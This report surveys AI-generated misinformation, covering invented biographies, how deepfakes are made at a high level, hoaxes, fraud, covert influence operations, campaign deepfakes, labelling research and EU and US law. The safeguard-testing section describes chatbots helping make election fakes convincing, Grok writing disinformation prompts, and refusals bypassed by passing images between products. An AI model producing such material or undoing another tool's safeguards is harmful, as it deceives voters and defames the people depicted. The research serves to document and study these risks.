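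Even at an error rate of 1% per claim, a biography with 30 claims has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰), if errors occur independently. Without search, the chance is about 68%. Most of these errors will be wrong years or job titles, which are far less serious than a false accusation of murder. The test also covers people who are well documented online. For someone like Holmen, who had no public profile, the safe answer is that there is no reliable information, and accuracy on biographies is weak evidence of how often a model will give that answer.

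Developers have the least control over models they have released for download. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had the lowest accuracy in PersonQA, at 15.5%. OpenAI can quickly block a name in ChatGPT, but not in copies of gpt-oss-20b on other people's computers. Google had the same problem in November 2025, when US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its open model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Google withdrew Gemma from its public testing site, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

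## Anonymous misuse of image, voice and text generators

Hadan and colleagues put abuse of AI tools first among the causes of misinformation, and much of this abuse comes from people who hide their identity. What they can do depends on how much source material, money and skill a generator requires.

### How the fakes are made

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, the developer takes a captioned picture, blends it with random noise and has the model estimate the noise. If x is the picture and ε the noise, the blend is

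√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a runs from almost 1 (a nearly clean picture) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). At a = 0.25, for example, the picture has half its strength and the noise 87%. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's estimate and the real noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the user's description in place of the caption. Some newer chatbots instead build a picture piece by piece, much as they generate text.

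A user can generate an image of an explosion that never happened from a one-sentence description alone. The training data usually contain enough photographs to depict a celebrity, but the user has to supply a picture to depict a private person's face.

A voice-cloning system takes a script and a recording of the person to be imitated. One part of the model converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and another uses that list to generate speech from the script. A short recording is enough because the developer has already trained the model on many other speakers. Microsoft showed in January 2023 that three seconds could be enough, and OpenAI's Voice Engine, previewed in 2024, used 15 seconds. Any politician's speeches provide far more. Related software converts one person's speech into another's voice while keeping the original words and timing.

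The face swaps that gave deepfakes their name in 2017 used an autoencoder. This has an encoder, E, which compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the list. The maker trains one encoder on pictures of two people but gives each person a separate decoder, D_A or D_B. Since both decoders work from the same encoder, the list comes to describe what any face has, such as a pose, an expression and lighting, and each decoder adds the features of its own person. Running a video frame x of person A through the other person's decoder,

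D_B(E(x)),

gives B's face with A's expression. The method took hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person and often days of computing. Newer models, trained on many faces, can work from a single photograph. Lip-sync software changes less, redrawing only the mouth in a genuine video to fit a new soundtrack.

*Evaluating the propensity of generative AI* (2024) noted that people without technical skills could produce disinformation as text, images, video or audio. In January 2024, robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording for a political consultant told NBC News that it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Google's Veo 3, released in 2025, generates video with matching sound from a written description, which used to require separate tools for the picture, the voice and the lip movements.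 Garbled lettering, once a common sign of an AI image, has become rarer.

### Hoaxes

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a Twitter account posing as Bloomberg posted a picture of smoke beside a building and said there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The account had a blue check mark, which anyone could buy by then. The AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors* page says major accounts reportedly spread the image before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. The local fire department published a denial at 10:27.

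CNN's timeline of the trading shows the S&P 500 index slightly up at 10:06, down 0.15% at 10:09 and positive again by 10:11. Hadan and colleagues report a larger fall, of 0.26%. The index recovered about 15 minutes before the fire department's denial. The timing makes a link with the hoax plausible, but a fall this small and brief could have had other causes.

Analysts judged the picture to be AI-generated because it had visual errors, such as a fence that merged into the crowd barriers. Nobody has publicly identified its maker or the generator. A skilled person could have made something similar with ordinary editing software, so AI mainly saved effort. The Bloomberg name and the check mark, which the platform had sold, probably did more to make the picture believable than AI did.

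In the Philippine case, from April 2024, a YouTube video showed still pictures of Chinese ships while an AI-generated voice resembling President Ferdinand Marcos Jr's ordered the armed forces to act against China if it attacked. Philippine and Chinese vessels had been confronting each other in the South China Sea, and joint exercises between the Philippines and the United States had just begun, so listeners had some reason to find the order credible. The voice mattered most, because still pictures with an unknown narrator would have convinced almost nobody.

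The president's communications office exposed the fake by announcing that Marcos had given no such order. An official there said early findings pointed to a foreign source, but the government did not publicly say who made it. The channel had thousands of subscribers, a modest audience compared with that of the international news reports about the denial, so most people who heard of the recording probably learned at the same time that it was false.

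Some hoaxes show no real person. In June 2025 an elderly couple from Kuala Lumpur drove three hours to ride a cable car that did not exist. According to the AI Incident Database, they had seen it on TikTok in a video reportedly made with Veo 3 that showed an artificial reporter and happy visitors. The database has a single entry for at least 129 deepfakes reported before South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many fakes people make.

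### Fraud by impersonation

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

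Everyone else on the call was fake. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, because the supposed colleagues hardly interacted with the victim. The AI-generated video overcame a doubt that the written message had raised. Police had made no arrests when they announced the case that February, and the tools the fraudsters used are unknown.

Most AI-assisted fraud is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. One network, which gained victims' trust before asking them to invest, opened a conversation with a remark about golf. Fluent messages matter because clumsy English used to be a common warning sign.

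Evidence about cloned voices in private calls is weaker. A parent who gets a call from a supposedly kidnapped child rarely has a recording, and a frightened person can mistake an actor's voice for a relative's. Victims may therefore report honestly what they heard and still be wrong that AI was used.

### Covert influence operations

An influence operation is covert when the people running it hide who they are or whom they work for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reported a Russian operation and one that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", which attributed Iranian messages to invented journalists.

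The Iranian operators invented seven writers and placed almost 100 articles in online publications around the world. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) gives the example of "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer, whose column in a small Florida newspaper warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. Similar pieces under the same name appeared in *Daily Kos* and *Middle East Monitor*.

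The operators used ChatGPT to create the personas, revise the articles and pitch them to editors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the network also generated social media comments that cast the US as an aggressor, Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, and Israel as an unreliable ally.

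The operation got articles past editors, but it is unclear how many people read or believed them. Even so, it reached further than an Iranian operation that OpenAI had stopped two years earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that the Iranian material had reached a meaningful audience. It placed that operation at the low end of category 2 on a six-point impact scale, meaning that the material appeared on several platforms but real people did not pick it up.

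Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps an operation produce more text and better translations, but not with its main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a credible way. The operators of Bogus Bylines solved that problem by getting real publications to run their articles. ChatGPT helped with this too, since small, short-staffed outlets look for polished prose and a plausible pitch from freelance writers.

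The Russian operation relied even more on people. It ran a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, to spread anti-Ukraine propaganda. Some of the people involved did not know they were helping a Russian operation, according to the AI-written summary that accompanies The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

People who run deceptive accounts also use AI for clerical work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically, and used it to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work. None of that text was false, and the public would never have seen most of it.

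Researchers can measure a campaign's reach without relying on AI companies' reports. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson University study that followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

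### What the tools' developers contributed

A developer can contribute to abuse by making a fake possible, by failing to refuse the request, or by leaving no way to trace the result. The developers of the tools used for the Pentagon picture, the Marcos recording and the Arup call are unknown, so it is hard to establish how much each of these factors mattered.

Identifying the tool used to make a fake can help link it to a customer, as happened with the Biden robocall. The security company Pindrop analysed the recording and concluded that it probably came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, but voters had already received the call.

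In the Iranian case, OpenAI both supplied the tool and exposed the abuse. Anyone can check that the articles appeared, and Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* separately examined one of the invented writers. But only OpenAI has the account records that connect the articles to ChatGPT, and it has an interest in publicising operations it has stopped. Its reports also cover only its own customers. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no account for a company to ban or log for it to read, so such operations are probably missing from the public evidence.

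OpenAI had less opportunity to prevent this abuse by refusing requests. Improving the English of an opinion column is an ordinary task, and writing a column against war with Iran is legitimate. The deception was in the seven false identities and how the operators used them together, which a filter that checks one request at a time would probably miss. A request for a realistic photograph of a crime that never happened is easier to recognise as a problem.

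### Tests of the safeguards

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular AI products between February and August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, and six chatbots disputed every theory even when pressed. The chatbots were much less reliable when the researchers asked for fakes.

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers who asked the major chatbots how to make false election content convincing. All of the chatbots helped. The researchers then asked for a hundred ready-made prompts that would work in any generator. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and its response said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this remark came from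 the standing instructions that xAI publishes. In later runs, Grok still wrote the prompts but left out the remark.

Every generator given these prompts produced some deceptive material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes examples including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added persuasive details nobody had asked for, such as government seals.

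Partial refusals were easy to bypass. The slower version of ChatGPT would not make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security but offered one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", labelled as fictional. The faster version then removed the label and restored the real name. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put them back. A safeguard in one product therefore gives limited protection if a competitor's product will undo it.

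The researchers repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that, among the companies behind the six generators, only OpenAI showed real improvement. ChatGPT now answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons, and Ahmed found that the gap between its two versions had closed. Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

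Another test from the same month was less favourable to OpenAI. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two results can both be right, because the Brennan Center's requests were mainly about fraud and official documents, while NewsGuard's were about named candidates, and a developer may restrict one subject but not another.

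The weak spot was different in 2024. *Fake Image Factories* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) found that all four of the popular tools tested did badly on pictures of voting, but only some did badly on candidates. Overall, the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The researchers counted a realistic, misleading image as a failure even if they had to reword the prompt to get it, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming one.

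Rates also depend on how strictly each developer restricts images of public figures. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok was the most permissive, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too*. OpenAI's Sora was highly restricted, but the company's ChatGPT image generator allowed about half of the figures. All these tests show what a determined researcher can obtain, but none measures how often the public makes such requests.

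Norden said the Brennan Center had contacted all the major companies when it published its results in August. Those that had replied within the first week were "receptive" to talking, but Norden mentioned no specific commitments.

### Recognising the fakes

The Brennan Center also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had made. Some matched a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in 2026 that Grok had made a similar error, describing an AI image of a Jewish charity's burning ambulances as a real scene from the arson attack in Golders Green, London. The attack had happened, which makes such a mistake harder for users to notice.

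A generator normally has no memory of the pictures it has made, so a chatbot shown one of its own images has to judge it like any other, unless the software finds a hidden mark or reads the file's metadata (information stored with the picture). California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires large developers to include such information and offer free detection tools.

*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not check for these labels. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It read the metadata, identified more of the fakes, and was more cautious when it found no label. The law does not require one company's detector to read another's labels, so a chatbot may be given an image that its own company's tools cannot identify. A screenshot also does not keep the original metadata, so a missing label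 is poor evidence that a picture is real.

### Tools built to imitate people

A developer can block a general image generator from imitating real people without making it much less useful, because that is only one of its many uses. Voice cloners and face-swapping apps exist to imitate people, so the sensible safeguard is to require proof of consent. For example, voice-cloning software could require a person to read a new sentence aloud before it copies their voice.

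Many companies do not ask for that proof. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users only had to tick a box saying they had permission. Some people have good reasons to clone a voice, such as dubbing a film or restoring speech to someone who has lost it, but a tick box does not distinguish them from fraudsters.

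Apps that "undress" people in photographs are harder to defend, because their advertised purpose is usually abusive. A developer that advertises this purpose has chosen the harmful use, and is responsible for it however well the app filters requests. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, the office said that people had visited them 200 million times in six months. People can also use general tools this way. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in Grok after users had made it undress women in photographs posted on X.

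### Which abuse is misinformation

Sexual deepfakes, such as the fake nudes that students made of their classmates, harm the people they depict even when nobody is misled, and many sites that publish them openly label them as fake. They become misinformation when somebody passes them off as real, perhaps to discredit a politician or a teacher.

Private fraud often needs to deceive only one person. The Arup call deceived an employee, but the public knew nothing of it until the police described it, so it belongs only in a count of fraud. An advertisement in which a cloned celebrity offers free phones belongs in counts of both fraud and misinformation, because it makes the same false claim to everyone who sees it.

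The Iranian articles are harder to classify. Ahmed calls them "fabricated news stories", but the Hoskins piece that Mina describes was an opinion column. An argument against a war is not false because an Iranian operative edited it. The byline misled readers by presenting a foreign government's message as the view of an independent Western writer. That is enough to make the articles disinformation, though a fact-checker who tested only their claims might have found little to correct.

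## Deepfakes published by campaigns, governments and public figures

Hadan and colleagues put organisations that deliberately use deepfakes second among the causes of misinformation, and public figures trying to sway opinion third. An organisation that makes a deepfake, or directs an agency to make one, chooses what to invent, how to label it and where to publish it. A public figure who shares someone else's fake may not know it is fake, and controls only which new audience sees it and what comment to add.

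### A government account

On 22 January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had joined a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later, the White House's X account posted an altered version in which tears were running down her face. The White House called her a "far-left agitator" in the caption. Vice President JD Vance then reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

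The White House had often posted cartoonlike AI pictures (Fortune, 2026), but this one was realistic. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that it had no watermark or other sign of alteration. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that searches with image search tools found no earlier copy on the web. The White House therefore seems to have published it first, though nobody has named the person who made the edit.

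The correction came quickly because Noem had already published the original. The Associated Press (2026) reported that X users noticed the change, reporters compared the two pictures, and Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. When CBS News asked whether the photograph had been altered, the press office sent a link to a post in which White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr called the picture a meme and wrote, "The memes will continue." According to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, a later defence motion mentioned the picture and accused the government of bad faith.

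### Campaigns and parties

Election deepfakes often start from something the opponent really said. During the US government shutdown of October 2025, the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer told a news site that "every day gets better for us". The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's Senate campaign organisation, used AI to generate a video of Schumer repeating the line and grinning (NPR, *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI*, 2025). The committee defended the video by saying that these were "Chuck Schumer's own words" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The quote was accurate, but the committee had invented the grin and left out Schumer's explanation that Democrats had prepared to make health care the main issue.

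In March 2026 the NRSC made an 85-second ad in which a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out old posts on race, religion and transgender issues. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* points out that the fake Talarico also praised the posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", and that there is no evidence the real Talarico said this. A person familiar with the committee's thinking repeated the "real words" defence but had no comment on the added remarks.

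Some campaigns invent an opponent's entire quotation. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, published a deepfake video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that the shutdown might hurt farmers, "but I wouldn't know. I've only seen a farm on Instagram." According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Collins spokesperson said the campaign wanted tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". That is a reason to use new technology, but it doesn't justify putting made-up words in an opponent's mouth.

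Democrats have published fakes too, though less often in this election cycle. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a fake video of Donald Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, although Dale describes much of Newsom's AI content as clearly satirical. In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat running as an independent for mayor of New York, posted and soon deleted an AI ad in which criminals endorsed a rival, Zohran Mamdani. Cuomo's campaign said a staff member had posted it by mistake.

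In India, the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted an AI video in September 2025 in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's dead mother scolds him in a dream for using her in politics. Modi's party objected to the insult, and a court in Patna ordered the video's removal. The deepfake is a doubtful case of misinformation, because it had an AI label and hardly anyone could have mistaken a dream for a recording.

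The next month, Dutch journalists discovered that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' Freedom Party were running an anonymous Facebook page with AI images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, including one of police leading him away in handcuffs. Wilders apologised. Until the journalists identified the two politicians, anyone classifying the images by cause would have labelled them anonymous abuse. Other fakes may keep that label indefinitely. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports AI videos against candidates on all sides before Spain's election of 29 November, without naming their publishers.

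### Labels and the satire defence

Viewers can miss the AI label on a political ad. The words "AI GENERATED" were on screen for almost all of the NRSC's Talarico ad, but they were small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed them on first viewing. A later ad from the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, shows a fake Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary". The AI notice appears 20 seconds in, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

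Even when a deepfake is prominently labelled, viewers must work out which parts are untrue. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, with both a written and a spoken disclosure. The ad includes a fabricated family photograph and a board game with cards such as "Death to America". The group behind it, Front Line Action, said the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and people associated with his campaign. A viewer who hears the disclosure learns that the scene is artificial, but could still believe that El-Sayed holds the views on the cards. In Pennsylvania, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro gives the AI disclosure and immediately afterwards makes a false confession about favours for data centres.

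Labelling has become less common as AI ads have spread. In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 AI ads, 48% of which had a disclaimer. By September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed 164, of which 31% had one. If the second list includes all of the first, only about 27% of the ads added in between had a disclaimer. The true share of AI ads with disclaimers is probably lower, because the researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers and are more likely to miss unlabelled ones. However, the list covers any use of AI, including harmless scenes such as a Tooth Fairy short of cash.

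Publishers often describe their fakes as satire. In January 2026, during the Republican primary, Paxton shared an ad that showed his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The ad labelled the AI footage as satire in small text at the end. The defence is reasonable there, because few viewers would believe that the two senior politicians had really danced together. It is much weaker for the photograph of Levy Armstrong, where the only change could easily have been true and nothing in the picture hinted at a joke.

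### Public figures who pass on fakes

Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber who posts as "Mr Reagan", made the video with Kamala Harris's cloned voice. In July 2024 he combined real campaign footage with an AI voice that called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire", and put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared it on X with the comment "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, but without the title or any other sign of parody. X counted more than 100 million views within days, though a view means only that the post appeared on a screen.

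News organisations reported that the voice was fake, and Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. Musk answered that parody is legal in America. Kohls could fairly make that defence of his original post, which was labelled a parody, but it is harder to make for Musk's version, which left out the label. Musk also owned the platform, whose rules prohibited manipulated media likely to deceive people.

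The fake Taylor Swift endorsement spread in a similar way. Accounts supporting Trump had posted AI images of Swift and of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, at least one of them marked as satire. On 18 August 2024 Trump posted several of the images on Truth Social, the social network he owns, and wrote "I accept!" He later told Fox Business that somebody else had generated them and that he knew nothing more about them. An incident summary that says Trump used AI to fake the endorsement is therefore wrong about who made the images. But he added the words "I accept!", which presented the images as a real offer of support. Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September and said the false endorsement was one reason she was stating her position publicly.

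In September 2025 Trump posted a fake Fox News report in which an AI version of himself promised Americans access to "medbeds", imaginary machines that cure any disease. He deleted it the next day. His press secretary said only that he had seen the video, posted it and taken it down. On the Senate floor in January 2026, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin displayed a picture of a fatal shooting by federal agents in Minneapolis. The shooting was real, but someone had used AI to sharpen a blurred frame, and the software had left one agent without a head. Durbin's office said staff had not noticed the editing and regretted the mistake.

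Hadan and colleagues' category of public figures who amplify misleading AI content would cover both Musk and Durbin. The cause they label "swaying public opinion" fits Musk's post much better than Durbin's mistake. Researchers classifying an incident can usually establish that someone shared a fake, but they have to infer the motive from a caption, a deletion or a later statement.

### Do deepfakes deceive more than other fakes?

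In 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed news feeds that included invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren to 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the people who saw a scandal as a deepfake video believed it had happened. About as many believed the same scandals when they were presented as text or audio.

Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared political videos with transcripts in two experiments with 7,609 Americans, published in 2021. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video, but the videos changed their opinions only slightly more than the transcripts did. Matthew Groh and colleagues later asked 2,215 people to judge whether political speeches were real or fabricated. Participants judged more accurately with sound and pictures than with a transcript alone, because a voice or face can reveal a fake.

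These results suggest that video adds less to a lie's persuasiveness than many people fear. But most of the evidence comes from earlier generators, whose flaws made fakes easier to spot. Farid called the face and voice in the NRSC's Talarico ad "very good" and doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake. The experiments also measure belief soon after one viewing, while a campaign can show the same voter the same ad for weeks.

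A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation without changing opinions of their party. In a 2021 study by Tom Dobber and colleagues, 278 Dutch participants saw either a genuine video of the Christian Democrat leader Sybrand Buma or a faked version in which he seemed to joke about the crucifixion. The study, which did not measure votes, found that the fake lowered viewers' opinion of Buma but, in the sample as a whole, not of his party.

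### Do labels help?

In a 2025 paper, Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested several labels for misleading AI images on 7,579 Americans. Every label significantly reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on people's stated willingness to like or share the post.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warning people beforehand reduced the video's influence on their judgements of guilt but did not remove it, even among those who believed the warning. This matters for the "real words" ads because they are meant to create an impression of the candidate. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes at Purdue University, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading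 voters. His claim is slightly stronger than the experiments support, since the warnings did reduce the video's influence.

Labelling only some fakes may make the unlabelled ones more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2020 with warnings on false news headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, people considered sharing about 36% of the false headlines without one, compared with 30% when no headlines had warnings. Nobody has shown an effect of that size for AI ads, but the conditions are similar, because most AI ads in the Wesleyan list have no label.

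Labels can also hurt publishers who disclose their use of AI. Researchers at New York University tested AI disclaimers on political ads with about 1,000 people in 2024. The disclaimers made people think worse of the candidate who ran the ad, though many participants did not notice them. A campaign therefore has reason to omit the label where the law allows it, and otherwise to make it as faint as possible. AI labels are also a poor guide to whether content is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

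### Calling real recordings fake

If people know that any recording could be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, who saw text or video reports of real scandals followed by a response from the politician. Falsely calling a text report misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent, but the same claim was largely ineffective against video.

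Most people still trusted video when those experiments took place, so the exception may not last. Politicians already try to dismiss real photos and videos as AI-generated. In August 2024 Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit, which thousands of people had attended and many had filmed. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already confirmed that it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

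Nate Persily of Stanford University says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans trust elite institutions less and less to separate truth from falsehood, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". Official fakes could deepen this distrust, because a government that has published an altered photograph will find it harder to persuade people that a real one is authentic.

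### The EU's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required deployers, the people who use a generator, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. It has also required the companies that provide generators to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, as the law firm Reed Smith notes.

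The duty to disclose applies if the content would falsely appear authentic to a person. Intent to deceive is irrelevant, according to the law firm Covington, so a publisher could not avoid the duty by calling a realistic fake a meme. Publishers of satire must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that this lighter rule covers only "evidently" satirical work, which excludes ambiguous cases.

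The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer. An advertising agency is a deployer if it decides to use AI for an ad. A client that leaves that decision to the agency is not, so a political party could avoid the labelling duty by letting a contractor choose the tools. People who only distribute somebody else's deepfake are not deployers either. Under these rules, Kohls would have to label the Harris video, but Musk could repost it without a label.

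A deployer outside Europe can fall under the law by posting a deepfake on the open internet if the deployer foresees that people in the EU will see it. Read literally, that might cover an American campaign's post on X, though a European regulator is unlikely to pursue one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission has also published a voluntary *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), with practical steps for complying.

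### American state laws and the courts

No US federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. According to Solender, four states prohibit certain deepfakes in these ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure. Georgia neither prohibits ads like the one that showed Ossoff having beauty treatments nor requires disclosure in them, so the Republican group that ran it could legally do so without mentioning AI.

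FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that these laws often apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election and only to media intended to harm a candidate. Texas has one of the strictest laws, with up to a year in jail for publishing a deepfake video meant to deceive and to influence an election. But the law covers only the last 30 days before an election, so the NRSC could run its Talarico ad in March without breaking it. Many state laws also apply only to campaigns, not to social media users who spread the fakes.

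Enforcement also varies by state. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the candidate shown can sue in most states, but only the state can act in Maryland. In Montana and Virginia, candidates can sue over the unauthorised use of their likeness, much as a trademark owner would.

Courts have struck down some of the broadest laws. After Musk's post, Newsom signed two bills in September 2024. One prohibited materially deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a disclaimer. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued, and X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined him. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The disclaimer had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so it would have filled the screen on Kohls' video.

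In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. The ban on deceptive content violated the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech unless the government can show a strong reason to restrict it and does so narrowly. The platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. A court has since struck down a Hawaii law as well, over its treatment of satire. These rulings leave room for a narrower law, such as one that requires a modest label on realistic fakes and exempts obvious jokes.

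Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge from Kohls. In January 2025, however, the judge excluded a statement on the dangers of deepfakes by the state's expert witness on misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford. Hancock had used a chatbot to help draft the statement, and it cited academic papers that did not exist.

| Party | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that makes and publishes a deepfake | Must disclose it, with a lighter rule for evident satire | Bans or disclosure rules in 31 states, often only near an election |
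| Public figure who reposts it | No labelling duty | Outside many state laws |
| Developer of the generator | Must add marks that software can detect | No general federal duty; California requires marks from large developers |
| Platform that carries it | No labelling duty under this Act; the largest have other duties to reduce risks to elections | Federal law shields it from most claims over users' posts |

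### Platform rules

Google and Meta require advertisers to disclose realistic AI content in political ads in the United States. In the EU, both stopped carrying political ads in October 2025, so a party there can spread a deepfake on their services only through ordinary posts. These posts are harder to police because a company reviews ads before accepting payment but sees most posts only after publication. Reuters reports that Meta and X label some AI content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

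X's rules restrict misleading synthetic media, but Particle.news' *NRSC Posts AI-Generated Schumer Video During Shutdown Standoff* reports that the company left the Schumer ad up without adding a warning. The ad already had a small AI label, which may have been enough under X's rules. American television stations have less freedom to reject ads, because federal law forbids them to censor those from legally qualified candidates, although they may reject ads from outside groups.

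### Signed records and watermarks

Platforms could label fakes more easily if every file reliably showed where it came from. One method attaches a signed record, often under a standard called C2PA. The camera or generator computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the date and the software used, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then compute the fingerprint again. If even a single pixel has changed, the two fingerprints will not match. But anyone can remove the record, and many platforms strip it out when users upload a file.

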